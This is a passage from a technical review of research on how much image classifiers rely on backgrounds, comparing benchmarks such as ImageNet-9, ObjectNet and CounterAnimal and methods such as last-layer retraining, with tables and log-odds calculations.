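Accuracy on the background alone has risen as background evidence has grown by more than half. The gap has still shrunk by more than half, because the object now outweighs a misleading background in most images.

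The example assumes that the background affects a network's prediction as much when the object is visible as when it is covered. A real network might instead rely on the background mainly when it finds no object, much as people do. Its background-only accuracy could then rise without affecting the gap. In the example, the log-odds gap would grow from 1.0 to 1.6, but the published gaps mostly stay level or shrink as accuracy rises. So getting better at reading backgrounds probably affects predictions less when the object is visible than the example implies.

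Photographs where the object is truly absent can test whether stronger networks also mistake the background for the object more often. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) collected 75 photographs for each of 100 misleading features, such as bird feeders without hummingbirds and graffiti without freight cars. They distinguish harmless use of context, which only makes a classifier more confident, from cases where the feature alone produces the label. Their score, which would be 1 for a perfect classifier, is the chance that the classifier assigns a class a higher probability when shown a photograph of that class than when shown a photograph of the feature alone.

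ConvNeXt-L scored 0.803 when trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 0.910 when first trained on ImageNet-21k, while its ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.8% to 87.0%. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that ImageNet-21k includes bird feeders and eucalyptus as classes. A network trained on these classes can identify a bird feeder instead of mistaking it for a hummingbird, so learning to recognise background objects can make a network less likely to be misled by them.

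Among networks trained without the additional data, accuracy predicts the score less well. A ViT-B with 81.1% accuracy scored 0.850, above the more accurate ConvNeXt-L. The choice of photographs may have put ConvNeXt-L at a disadvantage, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that misled at least two of four networks, and one of the four was a smaller ConvNeXt.

### Three meanings of "depends less on backgrounds"

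The claim that better classifiers depend less on backgrounds can mean that they give background evidence less weight, that they lose less accuracy when it is misleading, or that they need it to classify fewer images. In the illustration, the stronger network gives the background more weight in absolute terms (0.8 instead of 0.5) but less relative to the object (about a quarter instead of a half), and it loses less accuracy. Whether it depends more or less on backgrounds therefore varies with the measure.

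Xiao and colleagues estimated how many images need the background by comparing a network's predictions on each original photograph, its Mixed-Rand version (representing the object alone) and its Only-BG-T version (representing the background alone). An image counts as needing its background if the network classifies the original correctly and the Mixed-Rand version incorrectly. In some of these cases the network also classifies the background alone correctly, and in others it needs the object and background together. For a network trained on ImageNet-9's ordinary images, these images make up about 35% of the test set. The background did harm in about 3% of images, where the network classified the object correctly on a random background but gave the same wrong answer for the original and for its background alone.

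The 35% is probably an overestimate of how often the network needs the background. The network's pasting loss is 12 points, so some of the images in the count may have failed because of a ragged outline. The network was also fairly weak, trained on only about 45,000 photographs.

For the pretrained networks, the published accuracies put limits on the share of images that need the background. That share is at least the drop in accuracy from Original to Mixed-Rand and at most the error rate on Mixed-Rand, so it lies between 34.9% and 43.9% for MobileNet-v3 and between 19.2% and 22.4% for DPN-92. DPN-92 needs the background for far fewer images, although it is more accurate on backgrounds alone. Its smaller pasting loss accounts for nearly two thirds of the difference between the lower limits.

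## Whether real photographs show the same trend

A photograph of a real object in an unusual place avoids the ragged outlines and odd sizes of a composite, as well as the accuracy loss that pasting causes. But it isn't a controlled test, because the light, distance and angle usually change along with the place.

### ObjectNet

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid crowd workers to photograph objects in their own homes. For each photograph, the system randomly picked one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. It then drew a box on the worker's phone screen to show how to line up the object. Because of these random choices, the photographs don't follow the habits of ordinary photography, such as showing chairs upright on dining-room floors.

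The workers took 95,824 photographs, and the team kept 50,000. These show 313 kinds of household object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. Most objects are near the centre and in full view, and in a preliminary test seven people named about 95% of the objects.

Barbu and colleagues tested six leading networks: AlexNet (2012), VGG-19 (2014), ResNet-152 (2016), Inception-v4 (2017), and NASNet-A and PNASNet-5L (both 2018). All six score 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the same 113 classes. Networks that do better on ImageNet also do better on ObjectNet, but the team saw no sign that the gap was closing.

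The gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy narrowed in log-odds, though not in percentage points. HyperAI's *image classification on objectnet*, a public ranking, lists exact ObjectNet scores for three of the six networks. Adding 40 and 45 points to each score gives a range for the network's ImageNet accuracy on the shared classes, which in turn gives a range for the log-odds gap.

| Network | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet, same classes (%) | Gap (points) | Log-odds gap |
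|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6.8 | 47 to 52 | 40 to 45 | 2.5 to 2.7 |
| Inception-v4 | 32.2 | 72 to 77 | 40 to 45 | 1.7 to 2.0 |
| NASNet-A | 35.8 | 76 to 81 | 40 to 45 | 1.7 to 2.0 |

For NASNet-A with a gap of 40 points, the calculation is

ln(0.758/0.242) − ln(0.358/0.642) = 1.14 + 0.58 = 1.73,

after rounding. Even the least favourable ends of the ranges put NASNet-A about half a unit below AlexNet. To match AlexNet's log-odds gap, NASNet-A would have had to lose at least 51 points.

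The two scales give different results because AlexNet's low accuracy on ImageNet limits how many points it can lose. AlexNet classifies about half of the ImageNet photographs correctly, and its accuracy on ObjectNet is only a seventh of that. NASNet-A has a much higher accuracy on ImageNet and keeps nearly half of it on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-9, accuracy close to 100% limited the gaps of the strong networks. The networks trained on IN-9L showed the reverse of the ObjectNet result, as their gap narrowed in points and stayed the same in log-odds.

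The gap has since narrowed in percentage points too. HyperAI lists a score of 69.5% for SWAG, a large vision transformer pretrained with weak supervision, meaning on plentiful but unreliable labels. Since ImageNet accuracy can't exceed 100%, SWAG's drop is at most 30.5 points. We can't infer from this whether a network trained only on ImageNet's labels could do as well.

### The background's share of the fall

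ObjectNet changes background, rotation and viewpoint together, so its 40 to 45 point drop in accuracy is not a BG-Gap. Barbu and colleagues tried to separate the three effects using ResNet-152. They ranked the four rooms by accuracy for each class, then averaged the accuracies at each rank across classes. Average accuracy was 15 points higher in the best rooms than in the worst. The same procedure gave a difference of 15 points for viewpoint and 20 for rotation.

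Much of the 15 points for rooms could be noise. ResNet-152 has an accuracy of 29% on these photographs, and a class has about 41 photographs per room. Even if the room made no difference, each room's accuracy would have a standard error of

√(0.29 × 0.71 / 41) = 0.071,

or 7.1 points. The best of four such numbers is on average about two standard errors above the worst, which comes to nearly 15 points. The true figure is somewhat lower because classes differ in difficulty, but ranking the rooms after seeing the results clearly inflates their effect. The team's observation that accuracy mostly recovers under the best conditions has the same weakness.

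More importantly, the comparison would not detect a loss of accuracy shared by all four rooms. Such a loss could be large, because bedrooms and kitchens are both unlike the backgrounds in many ImageNet photographs.

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, removed most of the background by drawing a box around the object in each of the 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and giving the networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for the whole photographs, which recovers roughly a quarter to a third of the fall. Borji's own code gave lower scores on the whole photographs, and cropping raised those scores by 20 to 30 points. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

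Removing the background accounts for only part of this gain. Cropping also enlarges the object and removes other objects, such as a mug next to the labelled banana, that a network might correctly recognise but be marked wrong for naming. The gain could also understate the effect of the background, because some background remains inside the box and tight crops differ from the whole photographs the networks were trained on.

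Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, found that cropping ImageNet's own photographs to the largest object lowers the accuracy of three strong supervised classifiers by 9 to 11 points. Part of that loss comes from scoring, because a prediction for a whole photograph counts as correct if it matches any object in it. Much of the rest probably comes from the classifiers' unfamiliarity with such crops. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, trained one small ConvNeXt V2 on crops and another on whole photographs, and both were 92.0% accurate on ImageNet images with reliable labels. Borji's networks therefore probably gained from cropping even though cropped images were unfamiliar to them.

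Borji estimated that at least 15 points of the ObjectNet gap would remain even if cropping added 30 points to the best published scores. Rotation, viewpoint and unusual examples of the objects probably cause the rest. Unfamiliarity with phone pictures taken at home seems to contribute less, since ResNet-152's accuracy rose only to 50% when Barbu and colleagues retrained its last layer on 64 ObjectNet photographs per class.

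A later version of *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports results for large ResNets on Borji's crops. The networks score higher on the crops than on the whole photographs, but scores improve from one network to the next in much the same way. Better networks therefore seem to gain on ObjectNet largely by recognising the object itself, from odd angles and in odd positions, and not just by ignoring the clutter around it.

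### CounterAnimal

CounterAnimal, a benchmark of animal photographs, comes closer to isolating the background. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They collected photographs of ImageNet animals from iNaturalist, a site for sharing wildlife sightings, discarded the poor ones and labelled the backgrounds of the rest by hand. The benchmark has 45 classes with two backgrounds each, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. It contains 7,174 photographs with the more common background and 5,926 with the less common one.

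The table gives results for 15 supervised ImageNet classifiers, ordered by accuracy on common backgrounds. The log-odds gaps are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Network | Common (%) | Uncommon (%) | Drop (points) | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 59.6 | 39.2 | 20.3 | 0.82 |
| VGG-11 | 73.4 | 56.1 | 17.3 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-18 | 74.4 | 56.1 | 18.3 | 0.82 |
| VGG-13 | 75.3 | 58.4 | 16.9 | 0.78 |
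| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 61.7 | 16.1 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-34 | 78.3 | 61.0 | 17.3 | 0.84 |
| ViT-B/32 | 79.8 | 64.4 | 15.5 | 0.79 |
| ViT-L/32 | 81.2 | 67.5 | 13.7 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-50 | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-101 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 13.6 | 0.74 |
| ViT-L/16 | 83.7 | 72.7 | 11.1 | 0.66 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 | 0.63 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 88.3 | 80.0 | 8.3 | 0.63 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.6 | 80.5 | 8.1 | 0.63 |
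| ConvNeXt-L | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 | 0.62 |

The drop in percentage points almost always shrinks as accuracy on common backgrounds rises (rank correlation −0.97). The trend is similar when the networks are ordered by ImageNet accuracy, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt-L.

The log-odds gap, however, stays close to 0.8 from AlexNet to ResNet-50, although accuracy on common backgrounds rises by 22 points. The networks trained on IN-9L showed the same pattern, but here the images are real photographs. The gap is about a quarter lower among the better vision transformers and the ConvNeXts. The difference between AlexNet and ConvNeXt-L is 0.20, roughly three standard errors if we treat the photographs as independent, so it is unlikely to be chance. Within the top four networks, the gap is flat again, but their accuracy drop still shrinks from 10.0 to 7.7 points, about as much as a constant log-odds gap would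 produce.

### How CLIP chose the groups

Wang and colleagues chose the "uncommon" backgrounds by CLIP's accuracy, not by counting how often each background occurs, so the name is loose. They ran one version of CLIP on all the labelled photographs. For each class, they kept the backgrounds on which CLIP was most and least accurate, if the two accuracies differed by more than 5 percentage points. The harder background is often unusual for the animal, such as grass for a polar bear, but for centipedes the harder background is grass and the easier one is indoors.

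None of the 15 supervised networks was used to make this choice, so it doesn't directly favour any of them, but it does affect the size of their drops. A search for the supervised networks' own worst backgrounds would probably have found larger drops, because CLIP learned from captioned web pictures, which may link animals with different backgrounds than ImageNet does.

Using a CLIP model to choose the background groups may also exaggerate the trend. That model gets only 67.1% right on the common backgrounds, fewer than VGG-11. The backgrounds that are hard for such a weak network may not be the ones that are hard for ConvNeXt-L, a problem that also affects Li's hardest pairing. The CLIP model also divides images into coarse patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and the two supervised transformers with patches of that size lose more accuracy than the two with 16-pixel patches. Small or distant animals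 could be hard for all networks with coarse patches, but finer patches also make a network more accurate in general, so the difference may have nothing to do with how the groups were chosen.

Distance and pose probably differ between the groups. Black storks stand in grass in the easy photographs and appear against the sky in the hard ones, where many must be flying. Cropping gives some idea of how much these differences matter. Janouskova and colleagues tested SigLIP2, a relative of CLIP, and expected removing the background to help a good deal in the hard group. But SigLIP2's accuracy was still 5.8 points lower in the hard group than in the easy group on crops, compared with 6.1 on whole photographs. They attribute the small improvement partly to imperfect detection of the animals and also to how the dataset was built. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) likewise argues that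 background cues alone can't explain the gaps it found with CLIP models.

If the same holds for supervised networks, CounterAnimal mostly compares easy views of an animal with hard ones. But supervised networks might behave differently, since Janouskova and colleagues found them more sensitive to changed backgrounds than vision-language models. No one has published the crop test for the 15 networks in the table.

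Wrong labels are a smaller worry. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 293 of CounterAnimal's photographs and 436 of ObjectNet's are mislabeled, about 2% of each set. These errors hardly matter on ObjectNet, where accuracy falls by 40 points. But if all of CounterAnimal's errors were in the hard group, they would account for nearly 5 points of ConvNeXt-L's 7.7-point fall.

### Supervised classifiers since ConvNeXt

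Recent studies of CounterAnimal have concentrated on CLIP and its relatives, so the best evidence on newer supervised classifiers comes from other photographs. Janouskova and colleagues used Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes with a strong link between object and background, and added new test images with rare backgrounds. On these classes they trained a ConvNeXt V2-Base, a design that reaches 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet. It classified 97.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly and 81.3% of those with rare backgrounds.

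A second copy, trained and tested on crops, fell from 97.8% to 85.9%. Cropping therefore removed about a quarter of the 16-point drop. This comparison is fairer than Borji's because the network was trained on crops. However, the cropping relied on a detector that was given the correct label, and the crops still contained some background.

The newest results for supervised classifiers, from 2026, come from tests with missing surroundings rather than misleading ones. When Volkov and colleagues cropped ImageNet photographs to each object they had labelled, accuracy fell by 25 points for EfficientNetV2, 31 for EfficientNet-L2 and 34 for EVA-02, a large vision transformer. The models that were more accurate on whole photographs lost more, with whole-photograph accuracies ranging from 88.3% for EfficientNetV2 to 91.4% for EVA-02. Many of the crops are tiny, so the losses don't measure background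 dependence, but they also give no evidence that the strongest supervised classifiers have stopped using an object's surroundings.

### Composites and photographs side by side

To compare the tests on a common scale, we can plot the networks' log-odds on each test's harder images against their log-odds on its easier ones, as in the studies of accuracy on the line. As before, a slope above 1 means that the drop in log-odds from the easier images to the harder ones is smaller for better networks.

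| Test | Kind of image | Networks | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9, trained on IN-9L | composites | 5 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet-9, trained on all of ImageNet | composites | 5 | 1.13 |
| Li's hardest pairing | composites | 14 | 1.26 |
| CounterAnimal | photographs | 15 | 1.15 |
| ObjectNet, AlexNet to NASNet-A | photographs | 2 | 1.3 to 1.9 |

CounterAnimal's slope has a standard error of 0.03, which is probably too small because the 15 networks come from only five families. The slope falls between those of the two composite tests whose networks were trained on all of ImageNet. Because CounterAnimal uses real photographs, the cut edges and odd sizes of pasted objects are unlikely to have produced the composite trend, as Li's pasting control already suggested. In both the photographs and the composites, some loss remains at the highest accuracies tested.

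The ObjectNet gap in percentage points did not narrow between 2012 and 2018, even though better networks from that period had smaller BG-Gaps on the composites. ObjectNet also tests whether networks can recognize objects from unusual angles. Networks may have improved faster at that than at handling backgrounds, which could explain the steeper slope on ObjectNet.

Photographs can't yet show how much of the trend is due to backgrounds. *ImageNet-X* labels ordinary ImageNet photographs by what is unusual about them, including pose, background and lighting, and finds that networks with very different designs and training sets share similar types of failure. So a network that handles unusual backgrounds better may also handle everything else unusual better. Separating the two would require photographs of the same object in two different places, with the same pose, distance and lighting. ObjectNet's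 phone app already controls pose and viewpoint, so such a test looks feasible for household objects, though not for wild animals such as storks.

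## Why classifiers of equal accuracy differ

EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50 have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 77.2% and 77.6%, but their BG-Gaps are 11.9 and 6.0 points. Most of the difference comes from images with random backgrounds. ResNet-50 is more accurate by 2.6 points on Mixed-Same and by 8.5 points on Mixed-Rand. The difference remains on a log-odds scale, where the gaps are 0.62 and 0.37, more than three standard errors apart. Even with the larger BG-Gap of 7.3 points that Paul and Chen quote for ResNet-50, the two networks would differ by 4.6 points.

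Other tests contain similar pairs. On the best cut-outs in ImageNet-BG, MobileNet V3 and VGG-19 both classify 79.5% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Moving the objects from abstract to real backgrounds lowers the accuracy of MobileNet V3 by another 10.8 points and that of VGG-19 by only 5.1. In Li's test, ReXNet-R and XCiT-S24 both have an ImageNet accuracy of 82.6%, but their drops are 7.7 and 3.2 points. Chance could explain the difference between these two drops, since each comes from a single classifier.

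Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine the gap. But the networks in each pair differ in architecture, size and training all at once, so we can't tell from these pairs what does determine it. Experiments that change one of these factors at a time are more useful.

### The backgrounds in the training images

Changing the backgrounds that a network sees in training has the largest known effect. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each version of ImageNet-9, always with the same number of images, and tested every network on every version. The table shows the results for five of these networks. The BG-Gaps are in percentage points, calculated before rounding, and the other numbers are percentages.

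| Trained on | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | Only-BG-T | BG-Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 40.5 | 20.2 |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 45.4 | 41.6 | 23.0 |
| Only-FG | 54.6 | 47.6 | 35.9 | 33.0 | 22.6 | 11.8 |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Mixed-Next | 52.3 | 48.5 | 53.3 | 78.1 | 8.2 | −4.8 |

The networks trained on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand are nearly ideal to compare because they share an architecture, both learned from pasted images, and have similar accuracies on ordinary photographs (75.0% and 73.2%). They differ in whether the training backgrounds matched the object's class. The network trained on Mixed-Same, where the backgrounds did match, has a BG-Gap of 23.0 points, and the other has none.

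Training on Mixed-Next even makes the BG-Gap negative. Those images always place an object on a background from the next class, so the background predicts the label, and the network learned this rule. It is less accurate when the background matches the object's class than when the background is random, and on backgrounds alone it scores 8.2%, below the 11.1% expected from guessing. The BG-Gap thus reflects the associations in the training images, and the ResNet-50 architecture does not guarantee that it is positive.

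Training without backgrounds doesn't eliminate the BG-Gap, which is still 11.8 points for the network trained on Only-FG, where objects appear on black. One likely reason is that some of the training cut-outs, which nobody checked by hand, still included parts of the background. Another is that training on black backgrounds doesn't train a network to ignore real ones.

These results show how much two networks of similar accuracy can differ. They can't explain the difference between EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50, because both learned from ImageNet's ordinary photographs.

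### ImageNet and its nine-class subset

A ResNet-50 has a BG-Gap of 6.0 points when trained on all of ImageNet and 14.3 when trained on IN-9L. Its accuracy on Original is nearly the same, 96.2% and 96.3%. Xiao and colleagues took the smaller gap to mean that training on ImageNet makes a network less dependent on backgrounds.

However, the network trained on ImageNet has the smaller gap almost entirely because it gains less from a suitable background. It gets 82.3% on Mixed-Same, against 89.9% for the network trained on IN-9L. It copes only slightly better with an unsuitable background, getting 76.3% on Mixed-Rand against 75.6%. Its accuracy falls 19.9 points from Original to Mixed-Rand, and the other network's falls 20.7. For Wide-ResNet-50x2, the version trained on ImageNet has the larger fall, 22.8 points against 19.2.

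This may be partly because only a network with 1,000 classes can give answers outside the nine groups. Such errors could lower its accuracy on both kinds of pasted image and leave the difference between the two accuracies small.

Xiao and colleagues tested two explanations, finer classes and more photographs, but these account for little of the difference. Training with 144 classes instead of nine reduced the BG-Gap by 2.3 points (only about two standard errors), to 13.3. Accuracy rose slightly on Mixed-Next but fell on Original. The experiment may understate the effect of finer classes because it used 16 kinds of dog, while ImageNet has 116.

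Adding training photographs barely changed the gap. The network trained on IN-9L does have a smaller BG-Gap than the one trained on the smaller ImageNet-9 set, but the two sets also differ in which photographs they contain, and the gap in log-odds is larger for the IN-9L network.

Training on more photographs did help the networks use an object's shape. The network trained on IN-9L scored 21.8 points higher when the missing object's silhouette was visible than when a black rectangle covered it. The difference was 9.3 points for the network trained on the smaller set. A larger training set can therefore improve a network's use of objects without reducing its use of backgrounds.

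Xiao and colleagues did not settle why the ImageNet networks have a small gap, but they suggested that photographs from other classes might be responsible. ImageNet has 630 classes outside the nine groups, including scenery and things that often appear behind animals, and a network that has to name these is trained to tell them apart from the animals. Two findings fit this idea. Neuhaus and colleagues found an advantage for networks that had learned "bird feeder" as a separate class, and Li found smaller drops for classifiers with extra training data. One could test the idea directly by training on the 370 classes in the nine groups and then adding the others in stages.

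### Depth

A network with more layers might separate objects from their surroundings better. In *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020) tested this with ResNets of 6, 10, 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers. The 6-layer network lacked the usual skip connections.

They cut out ten objects from each of 27 ImageNet classes, including canoes, microwaves and park benches. They placed the objects on white, on scenes where such objects are common, and on scenes they picked as unlikely. Each network classified 38 sets of 243 images, and an answer counted as correct if the right class was among the network's top five. For comparison, 38 people saw the same kinds of image for 32 milliseconds each, followed by a scrambled picture that cut short further processing.

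People did best on white backgrounds, then on suitable ones, and worst on unsuitable ones. The networks also did worst on unsuitable backgrounds, but they did at least as well on suitable backgrounds as on white ones, and ResNet-6 did better on suitable ones. Deeper networks had a smaller loss from unsuitable backgrounds. When every set shown to ResNet-6 is paired with every set shown to ResNet-152, ResNet-6 has the larger loss in about 98% of pairs, a figure that was calculated from the published test statistic.

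Seijdel and colleagues checked more directly what the networks were using by adding noise to either the object or the background. Noise on the object alone reduced accuracy modestly on suitable backgrounds and severely on unsuitable ones. Noise on an unsuitable background raised accuracy. The networks were evidently using evidence from the background, which helped them when it suited the object and hurt them when it didn't.

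Their explanation is that deep networks perform "implicit segmentation". Each layer passes on a new selection of features from the layer before, and after enough layers most of the selected features belong to the object, even though no part of the network draws an outline around it. Maps of the activity inside the networks fit this explanation, with the response to the background fading gradually from layer to layer.

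If shallow networks are bad at this selection, they should benefit more than deep ones from having the backgrounds removed. Seijdel and colleagues trained ResNets of 6, 10, 18 and 34 layers on about 9,000 photographs of birds, elephants, horses and zebras, with and without the backgrounds, ten times each way. All four networks learned faster at first without backgrounds. When trained on whole photographs, the deeper networks soon caught up, but ResNet-6 stayed less accurate throughout. All ten ResNet-6 runs without backgrounds levelled off before any of the ten runs with them.

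This training experiment is the best evidence for the mechanism, but it stops at 34 layers. The comparison of the seven ready-made networks is weaker because deeper ResNets are also more accurate, so their smaller losses could follow from accuracy in the way the log-odds calculations describe. Counting the top five answers also brings the best networks closer to 100%. The team also measured how much the score for the right class changed when a grey patch covered part of the image. The score changed less in deeper networks when the patch covered the background, but on white and suitable backgrounds it also changed less when the patch covered the object, so some of the effect was a general tolerance of missing parts.

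Depth has a weaker effect elsewhere than these results suggest. On CounterAnimal's photographs, the log-odds gap is 0.82 for ResNet-18, 0.81 for ResNet-50 and 0.74 for ResNet-101. Among the networks trained on IN-9L, the 16-layer VGG has about the same BG-Gap as the 50-layer ResNet. Depth is also unlikely to explain the difference between the original pair, EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50, because both have 16 blocks of about three convolutional layers each. Depth may matter a lot between 6 and 18 layers and much less after that.

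### The training method

The training method can also change how much a network relies on the object and how much on the background. In 2022, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, measured this by adding random noise to the object or the background, one at a time. They collected outlines for about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, such as cars, dogs and ships. For each network, they kept the features it had learned and trained only a new last layer to name these ten classes. They tested it at seven strengths of noise, with ten random trials per image, for a total of about 350,000 trials for each type of network.

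Let F be the accuracy with noise on the object (the foreground), B the accuracy with noise on the background, and M the average of the two. The relative foreground sensitivity is

RFS = (B − F) / (2 × min(M, 1 − M)).

The denominator is the largest difference possible for a given average, M. If M is below 50%, the difference is largest when F is zero, where it equals 2M. If M is above 50%, the difference is largest when B is 100%, where it equals 2(1 − M). RFS therefore ranges from −1, when only background noise lowers accuracy, to 1, when only object noise does.

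Suppose one network scores 60% with a noisy object and 80% with a noisy background. Two accuracies that average 70% can differ by at most 60 points, so its RFS is 0.20/0.60, or 0.33. A stronger network scores 85% and 95%. Its accuracies differ by only 10 points, but two accuracies that average 90% can differ by at most 20, so its RFS is higher, at 0.10/0.20, or 0.50. The formula thus corrects for the ceiling, as log-odds do, but by a different rule.

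The main result for ResNets is that adversarially trained ones had the lowest RFS of all the groups, far below that of standard ResNets. They also lost more accuracy than standard ResNets when grey replaced the background. At each step of adversarial training, an algorithm slightly alters the image in the way that most increases the network's error, and the network then trains on the altered image. This makes networks much better at resisting deliberate tampering, and Moayeri and colleagues had expected it to make them rely less on backgrounds too. Xiao and colleagues had already found that adversarial training did not reduce the BG-Gap.

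Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on ordinary images, but this probably doesn't explain their low RFS. In the paper's *Supplementary* material, a ResNet-50 trained against strong alterations classifies 93.8% of the clean test images correctly, compared with 97.3% for one trained against weaker alterations and 99.1% for a standard ResNet-50. The strength of the alterations made little difference to RFS. Network size doesn't explain the result either. Larger networks were generally more accurate under noise, but the same pattern appeared among networks that all had about 23 million parameters.

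The base versions of ViT and DeiT, two kinds of supervised vision transformer, allow a comparison at nearly equal accuracy. Both have 86 million parameters, and they score 99.6% and 99.7% on the clean images, but DeiT has a much lower RFS. The ViTs first trained on ImageNet-21k, while the DeiTs used only ImageNet's 1,000 classes and made up for the smaller collection with heavy augmentation, meaning random changes to the training images. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the augmentation caused the difference in RFS, but ViT's extra training images could equally explain it.

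If augmentation is the cause, it might also help to explain EfficientNet-b0's large BG-Gap, since EfficientNets normally train with heavier augmentation than the original ResNets did. A fair test would train both architectures with the same settings. A study by You carried out part of such a test, fine-tuning six architectures on four versions of ImageNet-9's training images, with two runs of each combination. The study used these 48 networks to check a method for explaining a network's decisions, not to find the causes of the gap. Outside supervised training, *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares image encoders with the same architecture and pretraining data, and finds that those with closely matched accuracy also differ in how much accuracy they lose when the background changes.

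RFS is an imperfect substitute for the BG-Gap. Noise damages a background without replacing it with a misleading one, so a network could tolerate noise well and still mistake a fish on grass for a dog. RFS also depends on the noise level. It rose with stronger noise for transformers but hardly changed for ResNets, so the two groups can rank differently at low and high noise.

### The last layer

A classifier may have learned to recognise objects well and still rely too much on the background. If some of the features that reach the last layer respond mostly to objects and others mostly to backgrounds, two networks with equally good features could have different gaps because their last layers weight those features differently.

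Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, froze everything except the last layer to find out how much the weights matter. They began with Waterbirds, a set of composite images. In 95% of its training images, water birds appear on water or land birds on land. A ResNet-50 trained on this set classified only 73.8% of images correctly in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7% on the kind of bird it classified less accurately, close to the 94.7% of a network trained with uninformative backgrounds. A network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds scored 38.4% on the worst combination and 94% on grey. The networks had learned to recognise the birds, but misleading backgrounds still caused them to misclassify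 many.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a whole image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This supports the earlier assumption that evidence from the object and the background is additive, though only for a two-class task.

They then took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with a new one for the nine classes of ImageNet-9, and trained that layer on about 45,000 ordinary photographs. This network scored 92% on objects against black and 86% on Mixed-Rand. They trained the last layer of a second version on Mixed-Rand images, and that of a third on an equal mixture of Mixed-Rand and ordinary photographs. Both did clearly better than the first on Mixed-Rand, on objects against black, and on objects pasted onto paintings, which were not used to train any of the last layers. The version trained on the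 mixture lost very little accuracy on Original, whereas a ResNet-50 trained entirely on Mixed-Rand images loses 13 points.

The 86% on Mixed-Rand may also help explain why ImageNet training and IN-9L training give different gaps. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on IN-9L gets 75.6% on the same test. Both models choose among nine classes, but the one with features learned from all of ImageNet scores about 10 points higher, even though its new last layer was trained only on ordinary photographs with coarse labels. The benefit of ImageNet training therefore seems to lie largely in the features, and the 1,000-class output may have obscured it. Kirichenko and colleagues didn't measure Mixed-Same, so the BG-Gap can't be calculated from their result.

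Retraining the last layer removes only part of the dependence on backgrounds. The team placed each test object on seven new backgrounds, including a painting and several plain colours, and counted how often the prediction stayed the same as for the original photograph. The prediction stayed the same 87.5% of the time with the ordinary last layer and 93.1% with the one trained on the mixture, so it still changed a little over half as often as before.

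Kirichenko and colleagues also report that predictions on Mixed-Rand matched the background's class instead of the object's for 14.8% of images before retraining on Mixed-Rand and 11.2% after. These figures probably include the one image in nine (11.1%) whose background comes from the object's own class by chance, because a network with 86% accuracy makes errors on only about 14% of images. If so, retraining removed nearly all the errors in which the network predicted the background's class.

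Retraining the last layer also depends on what the earlier layers have learned. On Waterbirds, it raised accuracy on the worst combination from 6.9% to only 53.9% without ImageNet pretraining, compared with 92.9% when the network had first trained on ImageNet. In the study by Moayeri and colleagues, a newly trained last layer could classify objects on grey backgrounds without losing accuracy only if the features came from a transformer. Without the original backgrounds, the ResNets' features apparently lacked information that no choice of last-layer weights could supply.

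To test why EfficientNet-b0 and ResNet-50 differ, someone could retrain both last layers on the same Mixed-Rand images and measure the gaps again. If the difference between their gaps disappeared, the two networks had mainly weighted similar features differently, but if it remained, their features differ.

### Penalising the background

Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between evidence from the object and evidence from the background, so one can also change the quantity that training minimises. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, did this with a ResNet-50. In such a network, the score of each class is a sum of contributions from a grid of positions in the image. For the right class and each rival class k, let oₖ be the total evidence for the right class over the rival from positions on the object,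 and cₖⱼ the evidence from background position j. The ordinary loss for one image is

ln Σₖ exp(−oₖ − Σⱼ cₖⱼ),

where the first sum runs over all classes, and the right class contributes exp(0) = 1. Helpful background evidence lowers this loss just as object evidence does. Setpal and Liu replaced it with

ln Σₖ exp(−oₖ + Σⱼ |cₖⱼ|).

Now any contribution from the background raises the loss, whichever class it favours, so the best value for each cₖⱼ is zero. The method needs a rough outline of the object only during training, and another network supplied it.

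They compared it with ordinary training and five earlier methods, using ImageNet photographs and the altered backgrounds of ImageNet-BG. The table gives results for the version with the finer grid. All the networks are slightly modified ResNet-50s.

| Training method | Ordinary photographs (%) | Changed backgrounds (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 82.33 | 74.72 | 7.61 |
| Attention branch added to the network (ABN) | 79.91 | 69.07 | 10.84 |
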